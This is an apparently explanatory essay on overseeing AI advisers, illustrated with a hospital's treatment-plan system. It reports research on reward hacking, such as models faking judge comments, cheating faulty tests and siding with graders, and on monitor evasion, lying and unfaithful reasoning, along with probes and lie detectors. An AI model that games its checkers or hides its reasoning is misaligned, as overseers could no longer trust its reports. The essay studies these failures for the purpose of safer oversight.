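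In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. (RLAIF is training on feedback from an AI model instead of a person.) In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution, the judge gave eight verdicts on it, and the model's reward was the share that accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the critic's reward was the share that rejected it. In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, not for training.

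Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began inserting comments falsely attributed to the judge or to a critic that did not exist. Less than a third of the way through training, it was doing this in about 90 per cent of its solutions. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth about as closely as they had at the start, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

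Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with one and 77.3 when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap, though this amounts to only about two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues think the stability is more important, and for advice nobody can check they are probably right. A developer who can't measure accuracy also can't tell when to stop training before it falls.

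These benefits depended on limiting the length of the critic's statements. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe whichever side wrote more. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that models trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They mention concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

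Even with the limit, the critic was not especially honest. Kenton and colleagues had told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for objecting, so it learned to quibble about the wording of problems. When they weakened the judge, it also invented quotations. Letting the first model reply helped the weakened judge, although both models relied more on capital letters and accusations. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the truth. It improved only slowly, although a similar model easily learned to identify wrong solutions, so convincing a weaker judge of the right answer seems to be a separate skill from knowing it.

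Training also reversed the result about replies. In Elasky and colleagues' single trials, one statement from an untrained critic was enough. Kenton and colleagues found in early tests that a critic that did not train alongside the first model was no better than no critic, presumably because the first model learned to evade its criticism. A method that helps a judge may therefore stop working once a model trains against it.

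Both studies used problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no definite answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that only seems plausible.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even a judge who always reached the right verdict could be misled about something else. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A model could prove that the bridge is unsafe using only true statements, but choose ones that suggest the owner neglected maintenance. The opponent has no reason to object, because the verdict is correct and every statement is true.

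Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate, where the first model has to state many probabilities. Each can be slightly off without giving the opponent grounds for a challenge. By shifting all of them a little in the same direction, the model can convey information about a separate question with little effect on its chance of winning. The amount conveyed grows with the number of steps, so a long debate can convey a lot even if each shift is tiny. The analysis measures only how much information the record of the debate contains. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice the information or draw the intended conclusion, and they ran no experiments with real models.

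Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge a pattern as well as a single statement. Random errors tend to cancel out over many steps, but a consistent slant does not, so averaging over 100 steps can reveal a slant about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single step. The judge has to do more work, and the check only works with numbers that can be averaged. An oncologist reading a debate in ordinary language would have to notice for themselves that the statements about chemotherapy, though all true, were all about its side effects.

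## Using machines to check other machines

Even a short debate takes an oncologist's time. A hospital with thousands of treatment plans to approve could instead have a second AI system check each plan, and call a person only when the two systems disagree. This makes the advice safer only if the systems make mistakes on different cases. If both learned from the same flawed medical records, the second may approve the plans it should stop, and its approval would make the oncologist more confident in them.

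### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share *p* of the errors in the advice it reviews. If their misses are independent, both miss a share *p*². Otherwise the result depends on φ, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the checkers miss exactly the same errors. Once the first checker has missed an error, the second misses it too with probability *p* + φ(1 − *p*). Multiplying this by *p* gives the share that both miss:

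*p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*)

When two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, together they miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 6.4 per cent if their misses have a correlation (φ) of 0.6. With that correlation, the second checker catches only 36 per cent of the errors the first one missed, compared with 90 per cent of all errors. A correlation of 0.6 is realistic, since Shi and colleagues found the same figure for the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. They also found that people's errors overlapped less with a model's.

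Correlation matters more, in relative terms, as checkers improve. If two checkers each miss 1 per cent of errors, both miss the same 0.01 per cent of errors when their misses are independent. When the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.6, both miss about 0.6 per cent, or sixty times as many.

Adding more checkers may not help much either. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 because no system of this kind can detect 6.25 per cent of errors, and each system misses 4 per cent of the rest at random. Two checkers then miss 6.4 per cent of errors, as before, and a hundred would still miss 6.25 per cent.

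### Separately written programs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

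Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and on two of those tests eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

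The shared failures involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and several of these were in the program written by the student with the most experience of this type of software.

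Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If so, a developer who tests two AI systems thoroughly will lower each one's error rate, but the errors that remain will be more alike.

They cautioned that they had tested only one short program, and they thought N-version programming might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted. It was already in use. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and if they disagreed, the system disconnected so that the pilots could use a backup. On part of the Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. An oncologist has no such safe default, because delaying treatment can also harm the patient.

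Developers also cannot easily show that two systems are independent enough to check each other. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. For example, showing that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses would require billions of tests and a way of knowing the right answer to each.

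AI has made it easy to produce separate versions of a program, so Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, 27 of the 48 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, while about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently.

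Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. The task was to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but they found the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. Changing the programming language did little to prevent this. Among 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

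Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 tests on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would have been about 173. A majority vote works well when only one program is bad, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. The worst groups of three failed on 419 tests.

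In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs was fully correct 91 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for single programs. That gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24 per cent. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where a second opinion would be most useful.

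### Shared errors in language models

Models that answer questions can agree on the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. On the other, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

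Models from the same company agreed more than others, but models from different companies were not always independent. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after allowing for shared developers.

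This directly affects the results when one model marks another's answers by comparing them with its own. The judge passes a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, and fails a right answer if its own is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A hospital that used last year's system to check this year's could therefore reject the newer system's better advice because it differed from the older system's.

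Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions with a different measure. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. In its simplest form it is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by taking account of how confident each model was.

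Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a model from Meta's Llama family right 67 per cent of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent.

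Part of the trend with accuracy may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, and such cases will make up a larger share of better models' recorded errors. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with other models' failures, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed in the same places. The type of task may explain the difference, since a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers and one of them is often tempting. None of this research covers the strongest models of late 2026, so it would be risky to assume either that their errors have converged or that they haven't.

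A hospital can try to choose the best checkers for each question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a program to predict which of ten models would agree with human experts about a particular text, then let only the most promising ones vote. These panels matched the experts' ratings better than single judges or fixed panels did, and worked best with about five to eight members. But the program had to learn from cases that experts had already rated. The hospital could use it to choose checkers for questions like the 700 the hospital can score, but the program might be badly wrong about the other 300.

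Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect firms to rely on machine checkers anyway, because the cost of having a machine do a task keeps falling while the cost of having a person verify the result depends on human time. They call AI verification a tempting shortcut that produces false confidence, because blind spots are correlated. This is a prediction from an economic model, so estimating how much false confidence results requires measurements like the ones above.

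### Training a model against its own verdicts

Those measurements concern mistakes that models happened to make, but training can also produce mistakes that a particular checker is likely to miss. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the result, and hid them from the model and the training process. The model also had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of errors to study.

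Before training, the model accepted 72 per cent of its answers, and 21 per cent were correct. Afterwards it accepted 94 per cent, and 20 per cent were correct. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose by about three percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy didn't widen. The rise in acceptance without a rise in accuracy therefore came from rewarding accepted answers.

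A short derivation shows how acceptance and accuracy can come apart. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate, and *m* the share of right answers that the judge mistakenly rejects. The judge accepts most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so

acceptance = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Subtracting the accuracy *a* from both sides gives the gap:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*

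In one training run, *f* rose to 0.906 and *m* was about 0.035. With *a* at 0.2, the gap is 0.8 × 0.906 − 0.2 × 0.035, or about 72 percentage points. The gap averaged 73.5 points over three runs.

Since *f* can't be more than 1, the gap can't be more than 1 − *a*, which is small for a model that is usually right. When Zhou let a model reason step by step, it began with an accuracy of 84 per cent, and training produced a gap of only 9 points. This is reassuring for questions on which a system is known to be accurate. But nobody knows *a* for the hospital's 300 unscored recommendations, so nobody can say how large the gap might be.

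A small gap between acceptance and accuracy doesn't prove that a judge is good, either. If half of a model's answers are right, and the judge rejects a fifth of the right ones and accepts a fifth of the wrong ones, it accepts half of all the answers, so there is no gap despite its mistakes.

Zhou then added judges from other companies, accepting an answer only if the Qwen model, a Llama model and a model from Google's Gemma family all approved it. In its best run, the panel accepted 44 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 55 per cent after. The average after training, over three runs, was 65 per cent. The Qwen model had trained only against its own verdicts, so whatever led it to approve its own wrong answers also led the other models to approve them.

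Correlated errors explain only part of this failure. After training, the three judges separately accepted 91, 57 and 92 per cent of the wrong answers. If their verdicts had been independent, they would still have unanimously accepted 47 per cent, not far below the actual 55. The larger problem was how easy each judge had become to convince. The results were even worse when the panel's approval was the training reward. The panel then accepted 73 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41, and a larger Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 85 per cent, up from 56.

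In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model as both student and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs but did not rise in the other two.

### Making the judge commit to an answer first

Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and accepted the model's answer only if the two matched. Under this procedure, 1.2 per cent of wrong answers were accepted, even though the judge could see the model's answer throughout. When Zhou had only told the judge to solve the problem itself before judging, and to reject any answer it was unsure about, it accepted 71.9 per cent of wrong answers.

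Zhou's explanation is that a judge looking at a proposed answer mostly assesses whether it seems plausible. Once the judge has committed to an answer of its own, plausibility no longer matters, and a wrong answer can pass only if the judge has independently made the same mistake. The false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the judge's own error rate:

*f* ≤ 1 − *s*

where *s* is the share of problems the judge solves correctly, among those that the model got wrong. Here the judge solved about 93 per cent, so the limit was about 7 per cent. The actual rate was lower because the judge's mistakes were usually different from the model's. The limit also gives a test of independence. A judge that accepts 71.9 per cent of wrong answers, when it could solve 93 per cent of the problems, cannot be working them out for itself.

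Committing to an answer first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, but they could change their answers afterwards. Zhou's judge could not change an answer after committing to it, because the rule for accepting an answer compared it with the one already on record.

Some of the improvement may have come from letting the judge write more. In the Gemma version, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (fragments of text), while the judge that solved the problems itself could write 2,048. The same small Qwen model solved about 20 per cent of the problems when it had to answer without reasoning at length and 93 per cent when it worked them out as a judge. Zhou had therefore paired a capable judge with a deliberately weakened adviser.

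The method fails with a less capable judge. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having judges of different sizes pick the best of 16 attempts. When a judge about twice as large as the original Qwen model committed to its own solution first, the gap between acceptance and accuracy fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. With the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

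An adviser more capable than its judge creates the same difficulty, even if the judge has high average accuracy. Suppose a judge solves 93 per cent of all problems, but the adviser makes mistakes only on the hardest ones, and the judge solves 40 per cent of those. The guarantee then allows a false-positive rate of up to 60 per cent. The actual rate could be much lower if the two make different mistakes, but finding out would require the correct answers to those problems.

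The method also needs answers that a checker can match exactly. Two oncologists might write different but equally good treatment plans for the same patient, and a rule requiring a match would reject both. A hospital could apply the method to parts of a plan, such as the dose or the tumour's stage. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to marking criteria or tests in advance for open-ended work, but has not tried this.

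Zhou also used the method as the training reward, and the judge then accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. Committing first stopped the training from making the model's errors more convincing, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

### When models learn what the checker accepts

Zhou's model learned to produce answers that a judge would accept. A model with a more general form of this habit would work out what the checker rewards in each new situation and produce that. It would be hard to recognise because it would behave well whenever the checker rewarded good behaviour.

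*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this habit. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that had not included safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. If a model acts only on what its developers want, its beliefs about the grader should not change its behaviour. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because a capable model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them or realise it was being tested.

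They then put the copies in a situation where finishing a programming task meant breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the effect of these beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. On 14 programming evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers on harmless matters of style, such as the type of quotation mark, though the trend was stronger on some evaluations than others.

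These were intermediate versions that OpenAI had not given safety training, so the percentages don't describe how its released products behave. The beliefs were also artificial, and in a real deployment a model might have no clear idea what a grader wants. But the result weakens the case for trusting a model because of its good track record. If a model behaves honestly because it expects a check, its conduct on the 700 recommendations the hospital can score is weak evidence of how it behaves on the 300 where it may expect no check, or one that a plausible answer would satisfy.

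Models can also learn from one another what passes a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a file showing whose code the tests had accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty.

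No agent could have been copying at that stage. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 out of 68 cheated. So describing how the check worked was enough to encourage agents to cheat it.

Seeing a successful cheat had a stronger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

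These agents were writing code, and systems that check treatment plans might behave differently. But the experiments show how systems that fail separately at first can start to fail together. If a hospital's checkers can all read a file of approved plans, and one of them approves a plan by mistake, the others may treat that approval as a precedent. Keeping their records separate would help prevent this, but it would also stop them from learning from the errors that other checkers catch.

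### Chains of overseers

The methods above work best when the checker is about as capable as the adviser. One proposal for supervising much more capable systems is to work up to them in stages. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if the steps are independent, their chances of success multiply. Ten steps that each have a 95 per cent chance of success would all succeed only about 60 per cent of the time.

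Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated these chances by having language models play games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the opponent's score is *H* and the guard's is *G*, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A guard rated 400 points lower should therefore win one game in eleven. Each model also had a general ability rating, based on people's preferences between chatbots. Engels and colleagues measured how skill in each role improved as this rating rose.

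Splitting a large gap in ability into smaller ones makes each step easier but adds chances to fail. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the game favours the guard. The table shows the formula's results for a final system 400 points above the first guard, assuming that skill in both roles rises in line with general ability.

| Guard's advantage against an equally able opponent | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
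|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

When a checker and the machine it checks are evenly matched, a chain of checkers is worse than a single check. A chain helps only if catching errors is easier than getting them past the checker, which is a version of the question of whether checking an answer is easier than producing one.

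Engels and colleagues used four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a secret saboteur through discussion. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program and the guard looks for it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while another monitors it. In Debate, the guard judges an argument between two models. For a system 400 points above the first guard, with the best number of steps for each game, the estimated chances of success were as follows.

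| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, models with greater general ability were better judges but no better at misleading judges when they debated. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the guard, mostly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Their faults were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

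These percentages are rough guides at best. The researchers told the models to play the opponent, and a system actually working to get past its overseer might behave differently. They also calculated the results for chains from single contests, without running a chain. They note that real steps may depend on one another in ways that reduce or worsen errors. An untrustworthy system that got past its guard would become the guard for the next system, and every later check would depend on its judgments.

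## Finding out whether the machine knows its advice is wrong

The methods described so far judge a machine by its outputs. Developers can also read the numbers a machine computes while it works, which may contain information that its answer leaves out. If a machine recommends a treatment plan even though its internal calculations predict that the plan will fail, an overseer who could read that prediction would find the error without needing a more capable checker.

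### Dishonest answers and honest mistakes

Suppose the advice against chemotherapy is wrong. The system may have predicted a relapse internally but recommended the gentler treatment because raters preferred gentle plans during its training. Or it may have given a gene reading the wrong weight and predicted no relapse. Reading out the internal prediction would reveal the error only in the first case, because in the second the prediction would agree with the advice.

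A model's latent knowledge is what it internally represents as true, whether or not it says so. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguish truthful answers, which are correct, from honest answers, which are the ones the system considers most probable. In one of their examples, a system answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed at zero. If nothing in the reports reveals the fault, "no wind" is an honest answer even during a gale.

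### The guarded vault

Even honest answers are hard to guarantee. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with an imaginary AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions with the best-rated video. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks perfect. But to predict that video correctly, the system must have accounted for what would happen to the diamond or the camera, so the information people need is somewhere inside it.

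Developers could add a part called a reporter, which answers questions using the system's internal calculations. They would train it on simple cases in which people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts the system's internal model of the vault into an answer. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two would answer the question "Is the diamond still in the vault?" as follows.

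| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and nobody can tell from the video | No | Yes | Yes |

When people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score in training. Adding cases that fool people makes things worse, because the labels are wrong and the direct translator gets a lower score for answering correctly. A reporter trained on oncologists' assessments of treatment plans might likewise learn to predict what an oncologist would think of a plan, information the hospital could already get by asking an oncologist.

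Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels. For example, a person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the result, knowing what other viewers don't. But a reporter could still score perfectly by simulating a very thorough person who checks for every trick people can think of, and it would then fail if the system used a trick that depends on physics nobody understands. AI assistants, including ones trained by debate, might teach people enough to label more cases. But explaining a pattern to people may take far more computing power than training a system to use it, so the system could still represent things that nobody can label.

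These arguments concern the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, and they think it possible that training would find the direct translator anyway. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the judge makes errors in training that a model can learn to predict, the model that scores best is always one that reproduces the judge's opinions. They also prove that if the judge makes no errors in training but would make some on other questions, feedback on the model's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. The proofs don't show how often training would produce a dishonest model, and they don't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the model.

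### Probes and the consistency condition

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that estimates something from these numbers, such as the probability that a statement is true. A typical probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

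*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)))

Developers usually choose the weights by fitting the formula to statements they have labelled true or false, without changing the model itself. But a probe fitted to human labels could have the same problem as the reporter in the vault, and learn to predict what people believe.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without labels. They take a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give it to the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They subtract the average activations for each ending, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. Let *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" versions. Exactly one version is true, so the two should add up to 1. The researchers choose the weights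 that make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over many questions:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would get a perfect score of 0 without the confidence term, but scores 0.25 with it.

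Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for probes fitted to correct labels. When models were first shown a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall. The model seems to have still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

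The researchers knew the answers to all of these questions, and they needed them for more than scoring. The formula gives the same result if "true" and "false" swap places, so they used the correct answers to determine which was which. (They also describe a way to do this without labels.)

### Other features that fit the condition

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of a question satisfies the condition perfectly. Suppose a probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 if the question contains the word "banana", and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms are then zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

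Farquhar and colleagues tested whether real probes would find such features, since the proof doesn't show that they would. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of questions about whether film reviews were positive. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the text described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave an opinion that the researchers had randomly assigned to her. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A probe on a medical system might similarly find what most oncologists believe, which would make it a human simulator.

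*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods and found none that worked reliably. When used to judge whether political statements were accurate, almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several probes helped only in some cases.

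Canavan and colleagues also fitted probes to easy questions with known answers, in the hope that the probes would work on hard ones. One probe, fitted to statements about which of two numbers is larger, was tested on pairs of computer commands, one safe and one malicious. It ranked them correctly 87 per cent of the time with a large model but only 67 per cent with a small one. This is encouraging, since the probe had not been fitted to any commands. But the researchers could measure the difference between the two models only because they knew which commands were malicious. They warn that on questions nobody can check, a method might fail without anyone noticing.

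### Lie detectors

Researchers have had more success detecting lies, at least when they tell the model to lie. Under the usual definition, a model lies if it states something it internally represents as false, so a test requires evidence of what the model represents as true. If developers train a model to claim that the sky is green, it may come to represent the sky as green, and then the claim is not a lie.

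In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) looked at seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. So they trained 13 new models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One of them believes that the user is a woman. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says no. But if the user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. In tests like this on tasks outside the training, the newer of the two versions used the hidden belief 78 per cent of the time.

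The researchers tested a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, an AI judge that read the written reasoning, and two probes. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 85% | 52% |
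| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

The AI judge scored 82 per cent on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which made the judge's task easier. All four detectors did better on more capable models when those models were told to lie. It is unclear whether this holds for lies that models learn in training, since all 13 trained models were similar in size.

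Cooney and colleagues also found that an earlier study had set a probe's threshold incorrectly. With a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, the probe caught 73 per cent of lies, not the 96 per cent or more first reported. Suppose a hospital used such a probe on 10,000 recommendations, ten of them dishonest. It would catch about seven of those and flag about 100 honest ones, so only about one flag in fifteen would be correct. The flags could still help the hospital decide which cases to investigate, but they would be far from enough to show that the system is honest.

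Probes may also detect something that tends to accompany lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated truthfulness from obedience by asking questions such as "What is 7 + 6?" with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, in square ones. Almost all the existing probes rated the wrong answer as more truthful because they had learned to recognise whether the model was following instructions, and the one exception failed another test.

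They also had models play characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When they placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play such a character, their version of the "did you lie?" probe ranked the true answer above the false one only 33 per cent of the time. They trained a new probe partly on examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer, so that it could not rely on whether the model was obeying instructions. The new probe ranked the true answer higher 98 per cent of the time. This is the strongest recent result for probes, but the researchers expect that others will find further confounding features. It is also debatable whether a model playing a character is lying.

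All of these tests used questions that people can answer, about trivia, established facts, or secrets the researchers had given the models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) similarly counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. On a question nobody can answer, researchers could still treat a model's ordinary answer as its belief, but they would be assuming that this answer is honest, which is what they need to find out.

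### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it requires no probe, and in Cooney and colleagues' tests it was the best way to catch lies that models had been trained to tell. But it helps only if the written reasoning reflects the calculation that produces the answer. A model could recommend tamoxifen for one reason and write out a different one.

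Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

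The researchers knew what had influenced the answer because they had put it there. They didn't need to know the right answer, so this is one of the few tests that would work on questions nobody can answer. A hospital could add a note to a patient's record saying that a senior consultant favours tamoxifen, and see whether the recommendation changes and whether the reasoning mentions the note. But the test only works for influences somebody has thought of. If the system gave too much weight to a particular gene, the hospital would have to suspect that gene before it could test for it.

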